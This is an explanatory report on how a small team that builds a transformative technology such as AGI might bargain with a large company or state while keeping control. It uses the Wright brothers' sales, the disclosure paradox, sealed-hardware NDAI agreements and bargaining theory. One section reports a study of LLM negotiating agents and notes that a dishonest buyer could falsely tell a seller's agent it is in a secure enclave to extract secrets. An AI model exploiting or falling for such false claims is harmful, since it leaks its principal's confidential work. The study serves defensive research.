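# Making an early deal with a large company or state to keep control of a transformative technology

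## What the strategy is and what it assumes

An early deal is an agreement between a small group that has built a powerful new technology before anyone else and a large company or government that wants it. The group offers access in return for money, equipment or protection, and a lasting say over how people use the technology. The lasting say distinguishes the strategy from an ordinary sale or licence, because the group needs the buyer to keep its promise long after it gets access. For example, the group may want to decide five years later whether an army can use its invention.

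The first mover is the person, team, company or country with the first working version of the technology. The counterparty is the company or state it makes the deal with. The strategy matters most for a transformative technology, one that can shift economic or military power on the scale of a whole society. Atomic energy is the usual historical example, and many researchers expect advanced AI to be another.

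### A team of forty and the stages of its deal

Suppose a company of 40 people finds a method that cuts the cost of one valuable kind of work from $1,000 a job to $10. The team knows the method works, but it has machines for only a few customers and almost no security staff. It expects rivals to find the same method within a year.

The forum post *What to do after inventing AGI?* describes researchers in much the same position. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) They have a small model that outperforms GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and they conclude that a version 100 times larger would very likely surpass human intelligence. They fear that publishing would start an arms race and that their own government would make them build the larger version immediately, despite their safety concerns. The poster had looked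 for guidance on whom such a team should contact but found none, and the post drew no comments.

If the 40-person team decides on an early deal, it starts with a demonstration. It invites a few large organisations to send real jobs of their own choosing, and it returns the finished work at a hundredth of the usual cost without showing how it was done. The organisations provide test material and their experts' time, and they learn before their competitors that the work can be done this cheaply. The team gets their attention but reveals that a method exists. It keeps the method itself secret because of the disclosure paradox, in which a buyer cannot judge an idea without seeing it but has no need to pay once it has seen it.

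The team then picks one or two of these organisations, opens serious talks, and discloses its finances and weak points. The counterparty promises confidentiality, sends someone with the authority to sign, and gets a chance to reach a deal before others bid.

During the bargaining, the two sides exchange little besides drafts and information. Each learns what the other most needs and something about the other's fallback, meaning what it would get if the talks failed. The talks also use up part of the lead that the team is selling. If they take four months, a twelve-month lead shrinks by a third.

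When the deal is signed, the team grants a licence, perhaps an exclusive one, and gets a first payment and promises from the counterparty. The counterparty gets a legally enforceable right to the technology. The team mostly promises to hand things over in the coming weeks, in return for promises that mostly require the counterparty to refrain from certain actions for years.

Then the team's engineers teach the counterparty's engineers what they know, and in exchange the team gets computing power, customers and protection. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, uses information obtained through compulsory orders to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other's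 teams, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical information. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own model was competitive. The team cannot undo this stage, because no contract can make the counterparty's engineers forget what they have learned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation."

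Under the agreement, the team then supplies improvements and collects its share of the revenue, while the counterparty supplies money and machines and runs the method at scale. Sooner or later somebody proposes a use that nobody discussed during the talks. By then the counterparty may be able to manage without the team, so it could attempt hold-up, which means reopening agreed terms after the other side has made commitments it cannot take back.

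### Payment, consultation, veto and residual control

"A say" over a technology can mean very different things. A control right is the power to decide how people use, copy or withhold the technology, and a right to payment is not one. For the 40-person team, the possibilities look like this:

- Payment: the team receives 5% of all revenue from the method and cannot object to any use of it.
- Consultation: the counterparty must tell the team about a new military customer 30 days ahead and listen to its objections, and may then go ahead anyway.
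- Veto: the counterparty cannot license the method to a foreign government unless the team agrees.
- Residual control: somebody thinks of a use that the contract does not cover, and the team decides whether it happens.

The FTC staff found several such rights in the AI partnerships, but the large companies held them. At least one cloud company received advance notice of its partner's important decisions, and Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, which is close to pure payment. The team's task is harder because it wants rights over a partner many times its size.

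Residual control, the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out, is the least familiar item on the list and the most important one for a technology whose uses nobody can foresee. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) argues that this right belongs to the owner of the asset. For example, a power company builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal that does not mention ash content. If ash content turns out to matter ten years later, the mine's owner decides what to dig. If the power company had bought the mine, it would decide instead, and could dismiss a mine manager who refused.

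The purchase also weakens the manager's position. When she owned the mine, she could act on a good idea at once. As an employee she needs the new owner's permission, and the owner can demand part of the gain in return. Hart adds that a manager whom nobody can replace keeps her bargaining power even as an employee. Most managers are somewhat replaceable, but the 40 people on the team are not at first, because only they understand the new method. Transferring their know-how makes them replaceable.

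A contract can also shift control depending on how the company performs. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of venture capital contracts, in which investors often gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and give up most of their control if the company does very well. A first mover could use such a clause to regain control after a success, but it could also lose control if it missed a revenue target because it had held back a dangerous product.

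The theory applies better to a mine than to a method, because a mine's owner can keep people out by locking the gate. Once other people have learned a method, its owner can only sue them for a breach, and must first find out that one has happened.

### Absorption and capture

The team can lose its say in two ways. In absorption, the counterparty takes in the first mover's people, assets or rights. The 40 employees become a department that can object to a superior's decision but no longer veto it. In capture, the first mover stays formally separate but the counterparty steers its decisions. The team keeps its own board and name, but one partner supplies nearly all its revenue and every machine it uses, and its managers rarely propose anything that partner would dislike.

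Absorption usually leaves a public trace, such as a merger filing, but capture may not, because the counterparty never has to give an order. The FTC staff found conditions that could lead to either one. In some documents, the companies acknowledged that the cloud company might one day buy its partner, and the agreements required the AI developers to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. This spending commitment amounts to dependence, which is weaker than capture. The staff also noted that the cloud companies had used their rights to influence their partners to varying degrees.

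### Why first movers hurry, and what haste costs

The main reason to make a deal quickly is that leads are short. The economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) found, using data from 100 American firms, that the detailed workings of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year, so the team's guess about its rivals is not unusual. In AI the lead can be shorter. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Their figure covers rivals who match a result by any means, including independent discovery, and a buyer who can get the same result elsewhere will not care how the rival reached it.

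Theft could end the lead sooner, because a team of forty cannot do much to stop a foreign intelligence service. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists stealing a model among the drastic steps that excluded countries might take against a leading project.

A small team may also need a partner to pay for scaling up. The forum poster imagined training a decisive model for a few million dollars. In an April 2024 interview quoted by FTC staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that only well-resourced states in control of laboratories, data centres and chip plants could be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far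 beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. If that is right, a small first mover in AI has little choice but to find a partner. A team whose method runs on modest equipment has more choice, because it can fund its growth from its own revenue.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". This claim depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems; without one, a four-month lead is worth roughly four months of extra profit.

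The most visible risk of rushing a deal is bad drafting. In late February 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for insisting on explicit limits. By the following Tuesday OpenAI was renegotiating. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports an internal memo in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new terms were to include an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and limits on the use of commercially purchased data, such as phone location records. OpenAI could reopen its contract within days partly because it was famous and its own staff were protesting in public, whereas a 40-person company with a secret agreement would probably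 have to keep the terms it signed.

A developer that rushes to make the first deal also talks to few bidders. In the Pentagon case, the sellers competed instead of the buyers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that the AI companies had let the administration play them off against one another. Rushing also leaves little time for outside scrutiny. Independent analysts and OpenAI employees asked for outside lawyers to read the full contract, but it had already been signed.

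### Whether the first mover can choose its moment

The strategy assumes that the team decides when to reveal what it has. There is a fairly strong argument that an AI company may not get to decide. Security officials watch for anything that could upset the balance of power, and they can influence a company without nationalising it. They can ask for regular briefings, send a couple of observers, or mention that existing export laws cover technology with military uses, and most companies would cooperate. Forethought similarly argues that a government has far more hard power than a company, can monitor it, and can take control, or threaten to, once the company is clearly becoming very powerful. Forethought expects an intervention that late to produce a hastily built arrangement.

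The argument is more convincing for a famous laboratory than for 40 unknown people, at least until their first demonstration. State interest in the famous laboratories, short of takeover, is already public. In June 2026 President Trump spoke favourably of partial public ownership of AI companies, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Altman was floating the idea of giving US sovereign funds 5% of the leading AI companies. A 5% stake is mostly a right to payment, but a team that plans to approach a company first, and the state later or never, should allow for the state getting involved early.

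### Four assumptions and the other choices

An early deal makes sense only if four things are true:

- The demonstration convinces. Somebody with money and authority has to believe in the hundredfold saving without learning how to reproduce it.
- The lead lasts long enough to bargain. If a rival appears in month five of the talks, the team has much less to sell.
- The promise holds. The counterparty has to go on honouring the team's rights after it has learned to do without the team.
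- The first mover's control is better for other people than the alternatives.

The team has at least five alternatives. It could stay independent and grow more slowly without a protector. It could sell outright for the highest price and give up any say. It could publish the method, which would prevent a monopoly but also make the method available to the people it would most like to refuse. It could stop work and keep quiet, which it estimates would delay the method by about a year. Or it could hand the method to a public body, such as a national laboratory or an international agency, and trust that body to govern it well.

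Even if the team can keep control, its control might not be better than the alternatives. In a note, Forethought favours a government-led AGI project over a private one, arguing that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for holding political power, and that a chief executive could outmanoeuvre or ignore the board. This argument covers only the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government, and Forethought does not present it as an overall verdict.

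*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds a legitimacy problem with both private and national projects. A private project would make decisions that affect all of humanity, with little guarantee of sharing the benefits. A national project would put one country in the same position and could help its government undermine democracy at home, and other states might see it as a threat. Either could end in power concentration, where one actor or a small group gains enough power to override everyone else's resistance. The 40 people may well have better intentions than the company or ministry they are negotiating with, but nobody outside the team chose them, and a contract that secures their veto doesn't let outsiders remove them if they use it badly.

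## Proving a capability without giving it away

The 40-person team has to convince a counterparty that its method works without revealing it. A buyer who has read a formula cannot hand it back the way a car buyer hands back the keys after a test drive. Economists usually trace this problem, called the disclosure paradox, to Richard Nelson's 1959 work on the funding of basic research and to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

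Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) give a small model of the paradox in *NDAI*. Suppose a team's method would be worth $100 million with a partner's investment and $40 million without it. The partner will not invest without seeing the method, but once it has seen the method, it can use it without paying. The team therefore shows nothing and keeps its $40 million, the partner gets nothing, and the other $60 million is never created.

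A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) helps only partly, because breaches are hard to detect and prove. Stephenson and colleagues cite a study of 1,600 start-ups by Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver, who found that many investment relationships never form because the entrepreneur fears imitation. An inventor can sometimes make a buyer pay after disclosure by threatening to tell the buyer's competitor, as in Anton and Yao's 1994 bargaining model. If sellers hide everything, the market may shrink. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes buyers who cannot tell good ideas from bad ones and so offer an average price. That price drives away the owners of the best ideas, which lowers the average further.

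### What a demonstration leaks

A demonstration can reveal that a feat is possible, roughly how somebody did it, or the complete method.

Knowing that something is possible can help a rival a lot, because the rival no longer has to wonder whether to try. Stephenson and colleagues argue that if the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had announced a controlled nuclear chain reaction, that would have been enough to steer competing programmes away from dead ends. A glimpse of the general approach narrows the search further. For example, a photograph of an aeroplane in flight shows how many wings it has and where the pilot sits, but not how the controls work. With the complete method, a competent rival can build a copy.

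Even a complete leak may reveal only an old version of a technology. The engineer Octave Chanute, a mentor to the Wright brothers, reported enough detail about their 1902 glider for others to copy it. According to the local-history site Dayton History Books, the French engineer Robert Esnault-Pelterie built a copy in 1904 that performed as well as the original. No French powered machine flew until late October 1906, nearly three years after the Wrights' first powered flights.

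### The Wright brothers refuse to fly first

By October 1905 Wilbur and Orville Wright had flown 24 miles in circles over a field near Dayton, Ohio. They then dismantled the machine and did not fly again until 1908. According to *What Dreams We Have*, a National Park Service history of the brothers, they would make no exhibition flight until a buyer had signed a contract, but the buyer could cancel the contract and pay nothing if the machine then failed to do what they had promised.

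This arrangement was a sensible answer to the disclosure paradox, because the buyer risked no money and the brothers settled the price before revealing anything. On 4 December 1905, Wilbur wrote that once "the goods have been partly delivered" it is a "poor time to bargain" (Wright, 1905, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). He thought buyers' disbelief was a bigger difficulty than price, and the brothers had to overcome it without showing so much of the machine that it looked easy to copy.

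The US Army was the hardest to convince. Fred Kelly's biography *The Wright Brothers*, which Dayton History Books hosts online, reproduces the letters. In January 1905 the brothers offered to supply machines, or all their knowledge and a licence. The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it did not fund experiments, though the brothers had not asked for funding. When they tried again in October, the Board asked for drawings and descriptions that would show how the machine was built, which was what the brothers were trying to sell. They then asked what performance the Army would require, and the Board answered that it would not set any requirements until somebody had produced a machine that flew and carried an operator.

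The British were more curious. In March 1905 the brothers proposed a price of £500 for each mile of the longest trial flight, with no obligation to buy if the machine could not fly ten miles. The War Office wanted its attaché to see a flight first, but the brothers offered him witnesses instead. The two sides exchanged 24 letters in two years, and the Wrights began to suspect that Britain mainly wanted to keep track of their progress. In August 1906 they asked for $100,000 for one machine with instruction, plus $100,000 for the data needed to build more. The officer who visited them thought the price was exorbitant. Britain turned them down that December and spent its money on its own research.

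France came closest to an early purchase. On 30 December 1905 the Wright brothers signed a contract with Arnold Fordyce, who represented a syndicate that planned to give their airplane to the French government. The syndicate had to deposit $5,000 by 5 February 1906 and the rest of the $200,000 price by 5 April. The brothers would fly only after the full sum was in escrow, held by a bank for both sides, and would keep the $5,000 if the rest did not arrive.

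A French commission came to Dayton in March and asked to see a flight. The Wright brothers refused, but they introduced the visitors to eyewitnesses and showed them photographs of the machine in the air. This evidence convinced the commission, which recommended the purchase. By then, a dispute with Germany over Morocco had eased, and the French government no longer felt it needed an aeroplane urgently. It asked for another year on its option and a guarantee that the machine would reach 600 feet. The brothers refused, and the deal lapsed.

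So the French deal failed after the proof had succeeded. In February 1906 the *New York Herald* wrote that the brothers were "either fliers or liars", as quoted by Science 2.0. Witnesses also convinced *Scientific American*, which had doubted the flights in print. It sent questionnaires to 17 witnesses, got 11 back and withdrew its doubts that April.

In December 1907 the US Army finally published a specification for a machine that could carry two people, stay up for an hour and fly at 40 miles an hour. It received 41 proposals, most of them fakes. Only three bidders paid the required 10% deposit, and only the Wrights had a working machine. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Things Are Looking Up*, the Wrights bid $25,000 on 27 January 1908. The Army accepted their bid on 8 February. Three weeks later the Wrights signed with a French business group, which agreed to pay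 them about $100,000 in cash and give them half of a new company.

Once they had contracts, the Wright brothers flew in public. On 8 August 1908 Wilbur made a short flight near Le Mans in front of France's leading aviators. One of them, Louis Blériot, said that "Monsieur Wright has us all in his hands." In September Orville flew for more than an hour at Fort Myer, Virginia. On 17 September a propeller split and the machine crashed, injuring Orville and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The Army had already seen enough to extend the deadline for the trials, and Orville completed them in 1909.

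### What secrecy gained and what the delay cost

Wilbur thought the secrecy had worked. On New Year's Day 1908, he wrote to Chanute that the brothers had had all the time they needed and that rivals had never seriously affected their plans. He still believed anybody else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently (Wright, 1908). Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circle in France, and in July Glenn Curtiss, an American motorcycle builder, flew more than a kilometre in a straight line.

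These flights do not quite refute Wilbur, because the rivals were not fully independent. The Wrights' US patent, granted in 1906, was public. Curtiss had also visited their shop that September, where he asked many questions and they showed him photographs of three of their machines in the air. Wilbur's flights in August 1908 were still far better than anything the French had done, so the brothers probably did keep most of their lead for as long as they kept the machine hidden. That lead disappeared quickly afterwards. *The Wright Brothers How They Failed*, an article in Invention & Technology, reports that 23 different aeroplanes flew at a meeting in Rheims in August 1909 and broke all of the Wrights' speed and altitude records. Some of those builders had learned from watching Wilbur, but prize money had also drawn many people into aviation, and the two effects are hard to separate.

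Because of the delay, the brothers lost more than two years of flying, the prizes they could have won and much of their reputation. It may also have lowered their price. In May 1907 they had asked the US Army for $100,000 for one machine, and eight months later they bid $25,000. The Army's Board had written that $100,000 was more than it had, which suggests that the price mattered, though Wilbur maintained that every negotiation would have ended the same way at half or a quarter of it. In their letters to the American and British governments, the brothers asked for no money before a successful trial, although Invention & Technology blames them for refusing to show the aeroplane without a sizeable deposit. They wanted a signed contract, and an official who signed one with two unknown bicycle makers risked looking foolish even if no public money was at stake.

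The Wright brothers' offers were simpler than an early deal to keep control of the technology. They covered price, performance and exclusivity, and left the use of the machine to the buyer. In December 1905, Chanute (1905) advised them in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* to sell to a single government that would keep the machine secret, which he expected would promote peace. Wilbur Wright (1905) replied that the brothers did not want the moral responsibility of choosing a government when they had "no means of knowing how it will use the invention".

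Once the machine was public, the brothers depended on their patent. They had invented a way to keep an aeroplane level by twisting its wings, and they claimed any system that moved the two sides in opposite directions. Curtiss used hinged flaps instead. The Wrights sued him in 1909 and won on appeal in 1914, two years after Wilbur's death. Bittlingmayer (1988) recounts in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* that Curtiss then made a small change to his controls, which forced the Wright company to start again. Orville sold the company in 1915. In a bitter letter to Chanute, Wright (1910) explained that the brothers had spent years trying to make a sale that would pay them without their having to exploit the patents commercially. On that account, the failed government deals led to the lawsuits.

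The American government ended the dispute when it entered the First World War. The successor company, Wright-Martin, was demanding $1,000 per aeroplane and sometimes getting it. The company gave way after Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take the patents. Under the patent pool of July 1917, manufacturers shared their patents and paid $200 per aeroplane, of which Wright-Martin received $135 until it had collected $2 million or its patent expired.

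Historians disagree about whether the government had to step in. Bittlingmayer writes that some firms were reluctant to accept aircraft contracts because they feared lawsuits. Katznelson and Howells, in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015), find that the patents did not block manufacturers and that officials invented the problem. Their summary for Oxford University Press, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), notes that the Wrights never stopped Curtiss from building aeroplanes and that the pool cut the Wright royalty to about 1%. Both accounts attribute the low royalty to government pressure. A first mover that gives up secrecy for a patent relies on a state that may also be its largest customer.

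### Demonstrations that show only results

The Wright brothers could not demonstrate a flight without showing their machine. A team that sells computation can keep its technology hidden more easily, because it can receive a task over a network and send back only the answer.

The simplest demonstration is to solve a hard problem chosen by the buyer. If a drug company sends a problem that its own chemists failed to solve, and the team returns an answer that works in the laboratory, the team has shown it can do something the company cannot. It is also harder for the team to prepare a trick when the buyer chooses the problem. But the company does not learn whether the team tried 50 problems and solved one, or how much the answer cost.

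Factoring a challenge number gives unusually clear proof. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on the difficulty. A buyer can generate a new number far larger than any publicly factored and check the team's answer with one multiplication, so neither side has to trust the other. Still, the answer doesn't show whether the team has a new algorithm or has rented an enormous number of processors. A one-hour deadline would make rented processors a less likely explanation. The demonstration also immediately reveals that encryption keys of that size are no longer safe, which may be the most valuable part of the secret.

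Proving reliability takes many trials. If the 40-person team completes 20 randomly chosen jobs without a mistake, its failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it fails less than 1% of the time, it would need about 300 successes in a row.

Cost is harder to prove than quality. The team says it can do a $1,000 job for $10, but a buyer who sees only the finished work cannot rule out that the team is secretly paying experts $1,000 each time. The team can make its claim more credible by completing many jobs quickly. Doing 10,000 jobs in a week would cost $10 million by the old method, which a company of its size probably cannot spend on a bluff.

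A trusted third party can check what the buyer cannot see, such as the electricity bill, the number of staff and the failed attempts. But a tester competent enough to check these things may learn a good deal about the method. The Wrights' witnesses were almost ideal because the farmers and the druggist who had watched the flights could describe them convincingly but had no idea how to build the machine. An expert who measures how much computing power an AI system uses learns something that competitors would pay for, and both the buyer and the team have to trust that expert.

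Cryptographers have a more exact tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The team could, in principle, prove that its method has a certain property and keep the rest hidden. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer may not know which properties to ask about. In their example, a buyer receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, assumes it is a forklift and ends up with an elephant. The buyer can keep asking questions, but each proof takes computing time and every answer reveals a little more.

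### NDAI agreements

Stephenson and colleagues propose letting the buyer inspect everything, but only through software that deletes the information if there is no sale. Their NDAI agreements rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a computer's hardware that runs a program while preventing even the computer's owner from reading or changing it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. According to Schlegel and Sun, Nvidia's Hopper chips can run AI models in this protected mode with a performance loss of at most 7%.

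The negotiation works like this:

- The seller and the buyer each decide whether to send an AI agent, a program that negotiates for them, into the TEE. If either refuses, they are back in the ordinary situation and the seller reveals nothing.
- The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget. The seller gives its agent the invention.
- Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over a price.
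- If both agents accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller together.
- If either agent declines, or time runs out, the TEE deletes the whole session.

The model assumes that the agents split the gain from trade equally. If the invention is worth ω to the two sides together, and the seller could get a fraction α₀ of that without a deal, the seller receives a share θ = (1 + α₀)/2. In the earlier example, α₀ is 0.4, so θ is 0.7. The buyer pays $70 million for a method worth $100 million, which leaves each side $30 million better off than with no deal. The main theorem is that, with perfectly faithful agents and sufficiently secure hardware, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium.

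"Sufficiently secure" means that breaking the seal must not pay. The invention is therefore divided among several TEEs run by different companies, so that at least k of them would have to collude to steal it. Let p be the chance that somebody catches the k colluders, and C the penalty each would suffer. Collusion does not pay as long as

(1 − p) × ω/k ≤ p × C

The threshold, Φ, is the largest value of ω that satisfies this condition. Stephenson and colleagues estimate it for five providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They assume a 4.4% chance of catching three colluders and a penalty of $7.5 billion each, roughly one provider's share of all future profits from TEE services. These assumptions give a threshold of about $1 billion.

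They admit that these assumptions are "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. The 4.4% figure assumes that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect. If each colluder instead had an independent 0.5% chance of being caught, which is their base rate, the threshold would fall to about $340 million.

If an invention is worth more than the $1 billion threshold, the seller discloses only as much as the hardware can protect. A team with a method worth $20 billion could safely reveal only a part worth $1 billion. Separating out such a part may be possible if the method is a collection of separate techniques, but not if nearly all its value lies in one idea. A transformative technology would be worth far more than $1 billion, so the protection is weakest for the inventions this report is about.

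The agents will also make mistakes. If the buyer's agent offers too little, the seller's agent rejects the offer and the deal fails. If it offers too much, the budget limits the buyer's loss. In one example, θ is 0.6 and the payment error is equally likely to fall anywhere within a set range in either direction. Without a budget cap, the buyer stops gaining on average when errors can reach 40% of the value of the best possible invention. With the cap, the buyer stops gaining when they can reach 60%.

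The paper calls the mechanism surprisingly robust, but its robustness depends on how much of the value the seller could get alone. With the largest errors the paper considers, up to twice θ, the buyer's expected gain is (6 − 11θ)/24, which is positive only if θ is below about 0.545. By the formula for θ, this means the seller could get less than about 9% of the value alone. The 40-person team could get 40%, so it would need much more accurate agents.

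The TEE also cannot make the other party obey a veto for five years. It can release an invention and a payment at the same moment because both exist when the agents agree, but once the method leaves the TEE, the team's control rights depend on the contract, as they would after an ordinary negotiation.

### Promising to forget

Schlegel and Sun treat deletion as a more general strategic tool. Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and other people can see when someone has taken it. Formally, a player who takes the pill can no longer distinguish situations they had learned to tell apart.

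One illustration of Arrow's paradox is an American agent who wants to sell a list of agents' names to the KGB. The KGB pays an intermediary before checking the names and holds the seller during the check. If the KGB is dissatisfied, its officers must take a pill that erases their memory of the list before it gets its money back. If it buys the list, it can make the seller take the pill too, so that nobody else can buy the names. People cannot forget on demand like this, but a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can come close if the hardware deletes the program's only copy of the information.

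Forgetting can benefit the one who forgets. In another example, a shop sells the same product to one customer on two days. If the shop remembers a first-day purchase, it will raise its price on the second day, so the customer is less willing to buy on the first. The shop then earns an average of 0.45 over the two days, where 1 is the most the customer might pay for one item. A shop that forgets charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 over the two days. A large company might gain in the same way from a credible promise to forget, because the 40-person team would be willing to show it more.

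How well forgetting protects a secret depends on how secure the hardware is. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that have extracted secrets from trusted execution environments (TEEs) by timing memory operations, watching which parts of memory a program uses, or exploiting the way processors run instructions in advance. Stephenson and colleagues recommend extra safeguards against anyone with physical access to the machine.

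### Whether language models recognise a secure setting

Even with perfect hardware, the seller's agent has to detect when disclosure is safe. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this ability in ten large language models (LLMs). Each model played a seller's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention. The test covered ten inventions and four scenarios, with five runs of each combination, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored each answer from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

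| What the seller's agent learned about its setting | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It was in a TEE, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It was in a TEE, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It was in a TEE, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

A bare claim of security raised disclosure by almost half. A passed check added very little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640 when the check passed, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each disclosed about 71% less. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models, by 40% to 99%.

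These results fall short of the full disclosure in the theorem. They also suggest an easy attack, in which a dishonest buyer tells the seller's agent that it is in a TEE. However, the experiment had no real TEE, and the models received only text describing the result of a check. Bottazzi and Park also had to assume that a model discloses more because it feels safer, which may not hold for every model. Newer models may do better. The seller may also be able to avoid the problem by having ordinary software verify the attestation before it loads the invention, and then instructing the agent to disclose everything, so that the agent doesn't have to judge its surroundings.

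### What sealed hardware cannot hide

A TEE can protect a method, but it does little to hide that the method exists. To persuade a large company to negotiate, the team has to tell it something first, and the company will remember that even if the TEE deletes what is disclosed later. News of the company's interest can also leak. Schlegel and Sun note that when an oil company wants to buy your house, you can guess that there is oil underneath. If a rival learns that a major AI company has spent weeks negotiating with 40 unknown researchers, it may well start looking for whatever they found.

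The threshold Φ depends on the chance of detection and on the business that a provider would lose. A government could bring both close to zero by secretly ordering three providers to cooperate and protecting them from the consequences, and the value that the hardware could safely hold would then fall too. The team could choose providers in different countries so that no single government controlled three of them, but that would not help much if one government could compel the chip manufacturer to sign false attestations. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies.

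A government could also bypass the hardware and go to the 40 employees, who would still know how the method works after the TEE deletes its copy. It could hire them, question them or, in some countries, forbid them to discuss their own invention.

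## Bargaining power before and after signing

Once a demonstration has convinced the counterparty, the two sides must agree how to divide the gains. The team's share depends mainly on what each side could do without the other, which changes a great deal once the counterparty has learned the method.

### How the two sides divide the gains

Most analysis starts from a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two sides' fallbacks, and u₁ and u₂ what they get from a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes (u₁ − q₁)(u₂ − q₂). If the two sides are dividing money and neither minds risk, each gets its fallback plus half the surplus, which is what the deal is worth beyond the two fallbacks combined.

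Suppose a deal between the 40-person team and a large company is worth $100 million. Without a deal, the team could earn $20 million from its few customers, and the company would earn nothing from the method. The deal therefore creates a surplus of $80 million. If they split it equally, the team gets $60 million in total and the company gets $40 million. NDAI agreements, the sealed-hardware scheme, divide the gains by the same rule.

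Now suppose the company has seen enough to copy the method and could earn 50 without the team. The surplus falls to 30, and the team gets 20 + 15 = 35. The method is worth as much as before, but the team gets 25 less because the company can now copy it.

The company's size does not appear in the formula, so a large company does better only if it has a better fallback or can wait longer. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that two sides who take turns making offers end up close to Nash's division when each round of delay does them little harm. In the paper's models, people agree because they are impatient or because they fear the talks will collapse.

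How the two sides split the surplus depends on which of these pressures is stronger. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the theory, reports that they split it about equally if the main danger is that an outside event ends the talks. If the main pressure is the cost of waiting, the more patient side gets more. For example, if a month's delay costs the team 10% of the deal's value and the company only 5%, the team gets a third of the surplus instead of half, or about 47 instead of 60. If each side instead pays a fixed cost for every round of talks, the side with the lower cost gets nearly everything. Real negotiations are rarely that extreme, but a team with two months of salaries in the bank is in a weak position.

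In these models the two sides agree immediately, because each knows how long the other can hold out. In practice neither side is sure, so a weak bargainer may imitate a strong one. The survey describes a model in which a bargainer who loses a lot by waiting accepts the opening demand, while one who loses little refuses and makes a counter-offer. So the team may have to turn down an offer it would like to accept, to hide how badly it needs the money.

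### When a rival bid raises the price

If the team can accept a rival bid only by ending the talks, the bid doesn't improve its deal unless it is worth more than the team already expects from them. Suppose the team expects 60 and a rival company offers 50. If that 50 were the team's fallback, the formula would give it 50 + 25 = 75. But the company in the talks knows that the team would not leave 60 for 50, so the team still gets 60.

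Game theorists call this the outside-option principle. A fallback in Nash's formula is what a side gets while the disagreement lasts, such as the 20 that the team earns from its own customers. An offer that a side can take only by ending the negotiation matters only if it beats what that side would get by staying in it. If the rival bids 70, the company has to match it, so the team gets 70, not the 85 that the formula would give if 70 were its fallback. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle on people bargaining in a laboratory, and its predictions performed well against those of the simpler method.

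The principle also affects the copying example. If the company has to break off the talks before it can start copying, the 50 it would get from copying is an outside option. That is more than the 40 it would otherwise get, so the company gets 50 and the team gets the other 50. The team's share falls to 35 only if the company can profit from a copy while the talks continue. This is quite likely after a full disclosure, since the company's engineers can start work before the talks end.

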